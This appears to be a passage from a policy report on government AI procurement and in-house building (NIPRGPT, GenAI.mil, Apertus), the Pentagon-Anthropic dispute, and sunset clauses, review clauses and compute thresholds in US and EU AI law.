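The contract money alone did not persuade Anthropic. Its agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. That is $100 million a year, or 2% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules. The supply chain label was a much bigger threat because it could also drive away defense contractors and other customers. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

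Claw Times, citing The Guardian, reported that by May seven other companies had agreed to the department's term of "any lawful use" on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Having several capable suppliers strengthened the department's position, as Hegseth pointed out at the February meeting. A testing agency that depends on early access to every leading model can't turn to another supplier, because testing OpenAI's model is no substitute for testing Anthropic's.

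Changing suppliers was slow even for a determined buyer. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude ended in early September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on September 11 officials still expected to need until October, about seven months after the order, to move all classified work to other models. An agency can reduce the risk of such delays by keeping a second supplier approved and by owning its prompts, test data and connecting software for use with another model.

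Government purchasing power would help testing more if officials used it to make narrower demands. A contract could require a company to give CAISSI access to each new model before government staff use it, to report changes in its safeguards and to fix serious weaknesses by a set date. Companies already accept security checks as a condition of selling to the government, so these terms should be easier to agree on than terms about autonomous weapons. But they would cover only companies that want government customers, and a company might be less open with testers if it could lose a sale over a bad result.

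CAISI buys too little to insist on such terms itself, so it would need the Defense Department or the General Services Administration to put them in their contracts. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was for two years. If the other three agreements are also for two years, the department will have to renew or replace all four by July 2027 and could add testing requirements then.

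## When governments build their own AI

A department that builds its own AI system is less exposed to contract disputes like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, but it has to keep the system current with far less money than frontier companies have. Few governments have tried to match those companies. Most public projects have trained a smaller model for a particular purpose or built a government system around someone else's model.

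### Three levels of building

The most ambitious option is to train a model from scratch. Staff collect trillions of tokens of text, train the model on thousands of chips for months and then teach it to follow instructions. A cheaper option is to download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on the agency's own examples. The cheapest is to use an existing model unchanged and build software around it, such as logins, document search, usage records and links to government data. Users may not notice the difference, and officials sometimes say they have their own AI in all three cases.

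The table gives rough costs, with chips at $2.50 an hour as before. The refresh times for the second and third rows are estimates.

| What the public body builds | Main costs | Time to refresh |
|---|---|---|
| A model from scratch | $15–22 million in compute for a model like Switzerland's Apertus, plus a large research team | about a year |
| An adapted open-weight model | about $70,000 in compute to retrain a trillion-weight model for a week, plus a small team | 1 to 3 months after a better open model appears |
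| Software and data around a commercial model | engineers' salaries and the company's charges | weeks with an approved supplier, months with a new one |

With the first two options, the agency has to pay to run the model as well as train it. Each copy of a trillion-weight model would need 21 chips and cost about $460,000 a year to run. An agency with hundreds of thousands of users would need many copies. Commercial companies spread that cost over all their customers.

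An agency can also wait for a commercial product. If its own project would take *B* months to build and an approved product would arrive in *W* months, building gives the agency *W* − *B* extra months of use. Officials can only guess at *W*, but they should write the guess down, because a two-month head start rarely justifies a project.

### NIPRGPT

The US Air Force guessed that it had time to build its own chatbot, and in June 2024 its research laboratory released NIPRGPT, named after NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. Commercial chatbots had become popular, and leaders wanted troops to have an approved tool before they put sensitive information into unapproved ones. The laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* called it an "experimental bridge" for use while the service explored commercial products.

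According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, a spokesperson described NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools that industry had put together with the laboratory. The Air Force did not train a new model. The models reportedly included versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and the government mostly contributed the secure system around them. According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), users could enter sensitive unclassified information, but not secrets, health records or personal data covered by privacy law. A military red team also attacked the system and its models.

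More than 80,000 people in the Air Force and Space Force tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and about 700,000 across the Pentagon had used it by the end of the program, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Those figures count everyone who tried it, so the number of regular users was probably much smaller.

The laboratory learned that people mainly wanted a chatbot for summaries, first drafts and help with programming. It also learned that neither the military's own computers nor its commercial suppliers had enough compute to meet the demand. In DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, called NIPRGPT "a research experiment" and hoped that commercial tools would "vastly surpass" it. When users asked for their own copy, her team often told them that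 a small company already sold what they needed.

The Army, which had built its own chatbot, CamoGPT, blocked the Air Force's experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, from its networks in April 2025 over concerns about security and data handling. Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on something they already sold.

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to its whole workforce of about three million. The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT during 2026 but moved the closure up to December 31, 2025. Users had three weeks to move their work. They would lose their chat histories, their files would not transfer automatically, and the Air Force had not given them an export tool.

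NIPRGPT still did most of what its makers had promised. It gave people an approved chatbot for 18 months before the Pentagon had one for everybody. The Air Force says the experience also shaped the requirements and safeguards for later systems. That is plausible, but the Air Force is judging its own project. The clearest failure was the shutdown, since the laboratory had expected from the start that something better would replace its chatbot.

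### What changed with GenAI.mil

A Pentagon official said that by September 2026, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 were using it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). He contrasted this with the "homebrew, bespoke models" of the past and said roughly 80,000 people had used generative AI before. That seems to conflict with NIPRGPT's 700,000 users, unless he was counting only the start of 2025. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher figure from another official. The counts are imprecise, but GenAI.mil clearly reached more people in nine months than NIPRGPT did in 18. Better models probably helped, and so did an email from the defense secretary inviting everyone to try it.

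Buying commercial models did not end the delays. GenAI.mil started with only Gemini. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that OpenAI's chatbot would join, but staff could not use it until August 31. The 203-day wait included what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, calls months of security testing. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release two or three major models in that time. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute over permitted uses stopped that.

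Government-built systems also need security approval, so avoiding the delay is not a reason to build one. Because of that delay, an agency can gain more from a good approval process than from a good model. If officials approve the surrounding system once and then check each new model quickly, they can replace models without restarting the approval process.

### How far behind is an adapted open model?

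A government might adapt an open model to avoid sending sensitive documents to a commercial provider. The Swiss canton of Ticino wanted to translate such documents, and a local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller version of Apertus for the job, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Translation is a narrow task, and a tool that translates well this year will still do so next year, even if better models appear.

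For more demanding work, the agency accepts a lag that starts with the gap between open and closed models, which AISI puts at 4 to 7 months for hacking. The agency's own delays come on top of this:

average lag = open-model gap + adaptation + approval + half the time between replacements

Suppose an agency takes one month to adapt a model and three to approve it, then uses it for six months before replacing it. The model is 8 to 11 months behind the best closed models on its first day in use and 14 to 17 months behind on its last, an average of 11 to 14 months. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, that average gap means the best closed models can handle hacking tasks about 5 to 8 times as long as the agency's model can.

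An agency with an approved commercial supplier could have a much shorter lag. If it took one month to check each new model and new models came out every two and a half months, its average lag would be a little over two months. If it first had to spend seven months approving a new supplier, it could lose most of that advantage.

The lag is probably longer for an American military agency. According to the Air Force's document, NIPRGPT never loaded a model from a "nation state actor." Chinese companies make the strongest open models, so an agency that rules those models out has to start from a weaker one.

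An 11-month lag matters much less for ordinary office work than for defending a network against attackers with newer models.

### Apertus, a model trained with public money

Apertus comes from two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center, CSCS. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Apertus*) set out to make a model that respected website owners' requests not to use their text, covered many more languages than usual and was open to inspection at every stage. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. Besides the weights, they released their code, intermediate versions and the scripts that reproduce the training data, little or none of which comes with an ordinary open-weight model.

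The main training run for the larger version, with 70 billion weights, took about 6 million chip-hours, or $15 million at $2.50 an hour, excluding failures and other interruptions. The team estimates that a well-prepared repeat would occupy 4,096 chips for about 90 days, which is 8.8 million chip-hours and $22 million. Britain's Isambard-AI, which uses the same type of chip, could finish the repeat in about ten weeks if nobody else used the machine. Neither dollar figure includes salaries or the many smaller experiments that come before a large run.

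Apertus came out in September 2025. Its team compared it with open-weight models of similar size, including Meta's Llama 3.3, then nine months old, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, then a year old.

| Test (score in %) | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
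| Common sense in 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

GPQA has four possible answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%. Apertus was ahead on common sense across many languages, but Llama did better on questions about Switzerland. The team attributes part of the weakness in mathematics to an extra stage of training that most rivals had and Apertus did not. Still, Apertus was behind older open models on most of these tests, and those models were behind the best closed ones. On such tasks, its lag at release was therefore more than nine months.

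The next version, Apertus 1.5, arrived in July 2026, almost 11 months later. OpenAI could release four major models in that time at its recent pace. The developers saved money by continuing to train the first version, and the larger model needed only 2 trillion more tokens. The new version can also interpret images and audio and reason before it answers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the smaller model followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. They also acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail open-weight ones.

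Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in CSCS's release announcement (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies." By its own aims, the project has done fairly well, though openness takes work to maintain with each release. AIAL, a research group that grades the training-data summaries developers publish, gave the first version an A for transparency but gave the summary for version 1.5 only a C. Public AI, which hosts the models internationally, expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

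### Two expensive programs from the 1980s

Apertus is modest compared with what governments once attempted. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, understand ordinary language and draw on large stores of knowledge. The government spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million at the time). The project's institute based its work on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. It designed special machines for this, with up to about 1,000 processors working together.

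The engineers built working machines, the largest with about 500 processors, and wrote the software to run them. But the project did not produce computers that could converse or reason broadly, and few companies wanted the hardware. Ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that buyers had little reason to choose a specialized machine with its own programming language. Logic programming looked like a reasonable choice in 1982, but by the time the ministry could see that it was a poor one, the whole project depended on it.

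The project's rivals took it very seriously at first. It helped persuade the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to start the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years to develop faster chips and better AI software, which it planned to combine in three military systems: a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval battles.

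DARPA did not get the general machine intelligence it had hoped for. Its vehicle could follow a road slowly but struggled on open ground, and the agency ended the vehicle project in the late 1980s. New managers moved money from AI to high-performance computing. The plan had assumed that advances in chips, software and applications would arrive in time to be combined, but they did not.

Both programs did better at training people. Japanese electronics companies lent young researchers to the Fifth Generation institute, who returned with experience in parallel computing. The institute also gave away its software, and its work on parallel logic languages influenced later research. DARPA funded speech recognition, new parallel computers and Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving vehicles, one of which steered with a neural network by 1989. Planning research that grew out of DARPA's AI funding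 also helped the military organize transport around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA officials later said the savings had repaid decades of spending on AI, though this estimate is hard to check.

The American program probably produced more lasting research because DARPA spread its money over many universities and companies working on different approaches, while Japan concentrated on one institute and one type of computer. Neither government could have known in advance which research would last, and some of it might have happened without them. But the record suggests that paying for several teams that can change direction works better than ordering a finished machine ten years ahead.

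### The case for building

The best reasons to build are secrecy, independence and expertise, and each calls for a different amount of building.

Los Alamos has shown that an agency that handles secrets can run a commercial model on its own machines, and the Pentagon plans to offer frontier models on its secret and top secret networks. Secrecy is therefore a good reason for an agency to own the computers and the software around the model, but it is a reason to train its own model only if no company will hand over its weights or if the training data is secret.

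Independence is a stronger argument, especially outside the United States. In 2026 the US government temporarily took two Anthropic models off the market and asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers. An open-weight model protects a government from most such restrictions at a small fraction of the cost of training its own. But the developer could stop releasing new versions, or could have trained the model on data that nobody outside can inspect. A government that worries about either may want to keep a public training team, even if the team's models are second-rate.

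The best reason for a testing agency to train some models itself is to gain expertise. People who have trained a model know what can go wrong in the process. The Apertus team, for example, dealt with a faulty chip driver that slowed its work unpredictably and a Linux flaw that crashed machines. Testers with this kind of experience may be better at judging a company's explanation of how a dangerous ability arose, or whether retraining would remove it. More than 100 people contributed to Apertus 1.5, so the project also gives governments a pool of experienced people to hire from later, although companies can hire them too.

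Testers can learn this by training small models, deliberately giving some of them hidden flaws and seeing whether their colleagues find them. With $1 million a year, a team could buy 400,000 chip-hours, about a fifteenth of what Apertus's main run used. But some abilities and problems appear only in larger models, so experience with small ones cannot replace access to frontier models.

The evidence against large fixed projects is stronger than the evidence for them. Better commercial products overtook NIPRGPT and the Fifth Generation machines, and Apertus was behind older open models at release. A skeptic could add that engineers who are building a chatbot can't be testing the companies' models. For general office work, an agency should usually buy AI products and build only the parts that let it change suppliers. It should adapt an open model when the task is narrow or the data is too sensitive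 to share, and train a model from scratch mainly to gain expertise or to guard against losing its suppliers.

A government that builds its own AI can limit the damage if commercial systems overtake it. The precautions that make it easier to change suppliers, such as owning the prompts and test data, also help in this case. The government can also compare its system with commercial ones after each major release and agree beforehand on a result that would lead it to stop. NIPRGPT's users needed an export tool, which the Air Force could have provided much more easily at the start.

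## Expiry dates, review clauses and thresholds that can be updated

Lawmakers can decide in advance when an AI law should end, much as an agency that builds its own chatbot can agree in advance on when to shut it down. They can also write in ways to update the law as AI changes. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose, such as health care or policing. ChatGPT, which came out 19 months later, could be used for many purposes, including giving medical advice, writing poems and writing software. The European Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, which was possible only because the Act had not yet passed. Once a law has passed, lawmakers have to rely on whatever means of changing it they included.

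### Four ways to keep a law current

A sunset clause ends a law, power or program on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to reassess a law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the reviewer finds. Lawmakers can also let an agency change a technical threshold, such as the amount of compute that brings a model under the law. Or they can require action when a measured event occurs. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give private testers seven days to report that a model's new abilities had invalidated an earlier favorable finding.

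| Device | What happens if nobody acts | Who has to act to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law or program ends | The legislature |
| Review clause | The law continues unchanged | The reviewer, then usually the legislature |
| Agency power over a threshold | The old number stays | The agency, sometimes with the legislature's approval |
| Trigger tied to a measured event | The required step begins once someone records the event | Whoever does the measuring |

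These defaults matter because legislatures often fail to act, even on subjects they care about. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to pass AI legislation before the midterm elections was "essentially shut."

### Why make a law expire?

A law with no end date stays in force until a majority has the time and the will to change it. If a law has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to show that it still works. An expiry date also helps opponents reach a deal, since a skeptic may accept a rule for three years that they would reject as permanent. And it lets lawmakers act on a subject they don't yet understand, then rewrite the law once they know more.

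American surveillance law has one of the better examples of an expiry date leading to reform. In 2013, leaked documents revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section expired on June 1, 2015. Supporters of surveillance needed a renewal, so reformers could demand changes in return, and a law signed on June 2 ended the bulk collection. The deadline gave reformers leverage, but they had learned about the program from the leak, not from a scheduled review.

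The Food and Drug Administration's drug-review fees are a more routine example. Congress has renewed them every five years since 1992, and each time the agency and the industry negotiate new targets for how quickly it will review drugs, which keeps the targets fairly current. But the industry helps write them, and in 2022 the renewal came so late that the agency's head warned of layoffs.

There are four main objections to sunset clauses. A useful law can lapse because nobody gets around to renewing it. A few politicians can block the renewal to get something unrelated. Legislators may avoid both problems by renewing the law automatically, without the review the expiry date was meant to prompt. And staff and companies can't plan while legislators decide.

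### Sunset reviews in the states

American states have tested expiry dates more than anyone else. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. These laws usually set end dates for government agencies. Roughly a third of the states later repealed or suspended their laws, largely because the reviews took a lot of legislators' time and often dealt with small licensing boards that cost little to run.

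Texas has kept its process going since 1977, longer than any other state that has used it so heavily. Most of its agencies come up for review about every 12 years, in these steps:

1. The agency writes an evaluation of its own work.
2. The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission investigate the agency and recommend changes.
3. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds hearings and votes on the recommendations.
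4. The legislature passes a bill to continue the agency, usually with changes. If it doesn't, the agency has a year to close.

Texas has abolished around 40 agencies this way and merged about 50 more. By the commission's own count, the legislature has adopted about four in five of its recommendations in recent decades. Most reviewed agencies survive with new instructions, so the process mainly serves to overhaul agencies on a schedule. Much of its success is probably due to the commission's permanent staff, who give legislators a detailed study by the deadline.

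The deadlines have also endangered licensing programs that nobody involved had proposed ending. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Texas Senate, used a bill to continue several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, as leverage for a bill restricting which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies open. In 2019 the legislature failed to agree on the future of the plumbing board, and the governor kept it open by executive order, using emergency powers from a 2017 hurricane.

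A 12-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, though a shorter one would need more staff. The state record is decent evidence that reviews can improve an agency, but weaker evidence that they need the threat of abolition to do so.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Cybersecurity offers the best recent test of a sunset clause. A company that discovers an attack may know which website or software the attackers are using, and other companies could use that information to protect themselves. But a company that shares it could face lawsuits, antitrust claims or public-records requests. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 leaves sharing voluntary and protects companies from these risks if they remove personal information first.

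*The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that Congress gave CISA 2015 an expiry date to force a debate about its legal protections and keep the law up to date. The act was due to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025.

#### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress has let the government's cyber information-sharing law lapse twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Each time, Congress revived the law in a spending bill. In September 2026, a stopgap spending bill moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). That extension lasts 72 days, slightly less than the time between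 OpenAI's last two major releases.

Almost everyone involved wants a longer renewal. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to extend the act through 2035, and administration officials have pressed for a simple extension. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't support a long renewal unless it also stops officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, calls him "the impediment." Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul has had an amendment to stop such pressure ready for more than two years.

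Paul's concern about free speech may be reasonable, but it has little to do with how companies share information about attacks. The sunset let one committee chairman hold up an otherwise popular law, much as the Texas deadline did in 2017.

Business groups are now trying to bypass the committee. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 of them asked the negotiators of the yearly defense bill to include a ten-year extension, which is in the House version but not the Senate's. As of November 23, the act was still due to expire on December 11.

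#### What the lapses did

Nobody seems to have published figures on how much information companies shared before, during and after the lapses. The evidence consists mostly of statements from people in the industry:

- The security chief of Health-ISAC, through which health organizations share threat information, reported that companies were less willing to share with the government and that less seemed to be coming back.
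- A director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that members were consulting lawyers more before they shared anything.
- Companies continued to share during the autumn lapse, according to MLex's *Companies still sharing US cyberthreat intel despite lapse of liability law*.
- Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, another sharing group, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change." He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting.

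The damage therefore looks real but modest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that the exchange of threat information between companies, and the market for some security services, "may collapse" without the act. That didn't happen in either lapse, but companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections soon, and they might behave differently if they thought the act had expired permanently.

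The effects of the sunset are also hard to separate from those of other events. The autumn lapse coincided with a government shutdown, which would have slowed information from federal agencies anyway. Daniel attributes a drop in federal cybersecurity alerts over the following year to cuts in staff and funding.

One remedy for a lapse is a retroactive renewal. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, the February renewal applies from the original expiry date. That helps a company that shared information during a lapse, but its lawyers could not have known in advance that Congress would do this. In *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine complained that the short renewals and lapses made it hard for companies to plan.

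#### Did the deadline force Congress to learn?

The act needed an update by 2025. The Congressional Research Service points out that the act does not specifically address AI, and that its definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control systems or devices such as home routers, which attackers now target. Daniel thinks existing definitions could cover much of what defenders need for AI, but he would add new threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

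Congress has made none of these changes. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) shows that the February renewal changed only the expiry date. CNAS concludes that the country got "no productive reform and repeated lapses" and recommends making the act permanent, or at least renewing it for much longer. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give lawmakers time to modernize it without a deadline a few weeks away.

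The record favors both of them over the current series of extensions, but a permanent law would not guarantee prompt action either. A 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks has no expiry date, yet the government missed an October 2025 deadline for the rule that puts it into effect, and the rule was still under White House review in November 2026.

### Review clauses in eight EU laws

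The EU generally prefers review clauses to sunsets. A 2026 legal study examined how well its recent digital laws can adapt, covering all eight that it passed between 2022 and 2024: the AI Act, the Chips Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, the Data Act, the Data Governance Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The study checked each law against 14 criteria in four groups:

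- **Monitoring:** whether officials have to collect data on the law's effects, and whether they get it immediately and in a form that software can read.
- **Triggers:** whether the law sets review dates, makes the reviews compulsory and defines measurements that should prompt a change.
- **Means of change:** which parts officials can alter without new legislation, and whether they can make the rules looser as well as stricter.
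- **Learning:** who can propose a change, whom they have to consult, and whether they have to assess its effects first.

The laws did best on scheduled reviews. Nearly all require one, usually every three to five years, and most also require officials to monitor at least some effects. But only the Digital Services Act gives regulators nearly live data, and only the AI Act and the Chips Act define measurements to guide a review. The European Commission alone can start a formal revision under all eight laws, so a national regulator that spots a problem has to persuade the Commission to act.

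The AI Act scored better than most. It has a board that can recommend amendments, and its reviewers must consider new technology as well as the law's results. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. Reviews of most other parts begin in 2028 and 2029 and repeat every four years.

The study is useful for comparing what the laws allow, but it does not show whether adaptable laws work better. Most of the scheduled reviews have not happened yet. Some of its criticisms may also matter less than they seem. For example, it faults the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act for review clauses that do not invite the Commission to propose amendments, but the EU's treaties already let the Commission propose legislation at any time.

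A review clause avoids the gaps that American companies faced in 2025 and 2026. Its weakness is that nothing has to follow from the Commission's report, however thorough it is. If the Commission does propose an amendment, Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate it, which can easily take two years for a contested law.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

The AI Act also sets a training threshold that officials can change more quickly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and so needs extra testing and reporting, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (additions and multiplications) to train it. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set the threshold at 10^26, ten times higher.

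Developers can estimate a model's training compute with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Switzerland's larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little below the European threshold. Since the main run cost about $15 million in compute, a run of 10^25 operations on the same chips would cost about $24 million, and one of 10^26 about $240 million.

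Regulators like training compute because they can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. But it is only a rough guide to ability. Meta trained Llama 3.3 with the same number of weights and about as much text as Apertus, but Llama did much better on general knowledge. Training compute also leaves out the extra ability a model can gain after release by working on a problem for longer.

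Even a threshold that is right when a law passes will go wrong in two opposite ways. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so they need less compute each year to reach the same ability, while the largest companies keep using more compute. The table is based on two rough assumptions, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year and that the largest training run grows fourfold each year.

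| | At the start | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for an ability that first took 10^25 operations | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Compute for an ability that first took 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Largest training run, if it starts at 10^26 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After three years, a developer could match a model that first took 10^26 operations for about $9 million in compute while staying below even the European threshold, so a law meant to catch dangerous abilities would miss the new model. But the largest training run would by then be 64 times the American threshold. A model trained with less than 2% of the leader's compute could still be covered, and a law meant only for the few most advanced developers would apply to many others.

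Lawmakers therefore need to decide what the threshold is for, because they have to lower it over time to keep catching models with a particular ability, but raise it to keep covering only the leaders. No single compute figure can do both for long, which is a good reason to use compute only as a first filter and use test results to settle the difficult cases.

#### Who may change the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. An amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period to six months. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that those rules should not apply.

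EU lawmakers granted the Commission this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews for another five unless Parliament or member governments object. Automatic renewal avoids an accidental lapse, but it also means the EU could renew the power without anyone reviewing how the Commission has used it.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make changes much harder than in the EU, where they take effect unless lawmakers object. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but it would take effect only if both chambers of Congress passed a resolution approving it and the president signed it (or Congress overrode a veto). Changing one number could be about as difficult as passing a new law.

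The bill's strictness is sensible because an energy secretary who disliked the program could otherwise make it useless by raising the threshold to a level no company reaches. Congress could get some of that protection with fewer drawbacks by letting a change to the threshold take effect unless it passed a resolution of disapproval, as it already does with most major federal regulations.

Speed would matter even with an easier procedure. Under the same threefold assumption, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. If the Commission spent six months preparing an amendment and then waited three to six months for objections, the new threshold would be two to three times too high when it took effect. The Commission should therefore base the threshold on the compute it expects to be needed at that point.

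### The Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation program

The threshold is one part of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the two senators introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers of covered systems would have to take part and hand over whatever the program needed, including model weights. They could not release a covered system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

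The program, whose main purpose is to inform Congress, would end seven years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and then update that plan every year. Congress would therefore have several reports to study before deciding whether to renew the program, which makes this expiry clause better designed than the one in the 2015 cybersecurity act.

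However, the sunset clause ends the program but not the developers' duty to take part in it, or the ban on releasing a system without doing so. A court would probably decide that nobody has to join a program that no longer exists, but one more sentence in the bill could give companies about to release a model a clearer answer.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote. The senators argued that recent break-ins by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger. But House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation, and President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

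### How much changes in three years or seven

Section 121 of the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has a much shorter sunset. For three years, it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models, but not how people use them. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the draft would also extend the 2015 cybersecurity act through fiscal 2035.

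The table compares these terms with the EU's yearly and four-yearly reviews. It uses OpenAI's 75-day release interval and AISI's two doubling times for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete.

| Term | New models from one company | Growth if length doubles every 8 months | Growth if length doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 5 | 1.5 doublings, 2.8 times | 2.6 doublings, 5.9 times |
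| 3 years | about 15 | 4.5 doublings, 23 times | 7.7 doublings, 200 times |
| 4 years | about 19 | 6 doublings, 64 times | 10.2 doublings, 1,200 times |
| 7 years | about 34 | 10.5 doublings, 1,400 times | 17.9 doublings, 240,000 times |

Suppose that when a law passes, the best model can complete tasks that take an expert four hours. After three years, models would manage tasks of about 90 hours (two weeks of work) at the slower rate, or 800 hours (five months) at the faster one. After seven years, the tasks would take about three working years at the slower rate and about 500 at the faster one, which is too long to mean much. These figures aren't reliable forecasts that far ahead, but they show how little lawmakers can know about the systems that a seven-year law will cover in its last years.

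A three-year expiry date is short enough for Congress to reconsider while at least some of its original assumptions still hold. It could also work better for a ban on state AI laws than for most other rules. AI companies want one national rule instead of fifty, so they would push Congress to act before the ban expired, and states could demand better federal safeguards in return. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers. Companies might then face several state laws, but nobody would lose an existing federal protection against dangerous models.

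The risk of automatic renewal applies here too. After three years, companies would have organized their work around the national rule, and states might have lost the staff who worked on AI laws. Congress could find it easiest to push back the expiry date, as it did with the cybersecurity act. An independent report on the ban's effects, due a year before expiry, would at least make it more embarrassing for Congress to renew the ban carelessly.

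### Rules that expire and agencies that last

Of the two American proposals, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would set an expiry date for the testing program itself, while the Great American AI Act would set one for a rule but establish the American testing center in law, under its earlier name, CAISI. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists no expiry date for the center.

Expiry dates suit rules better than they suit testing agencies. A rule about AI development depends on assumptions that can become wrong within a few years, and Congress can restore most of a rule after a short lapse by putting the same words back into force. Even a short lapse can do harm, as companies that share threat information found. But a testing agency depends mainly on its staff, and the good ones would start looking for other jobs long before the agency expired. In the sixth year of the Hawley-Blumenthal program,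 a manager could not promise a new researcher even two years of work. Congress would also lose its testers just when it needed them to judge whether the rules were still right.

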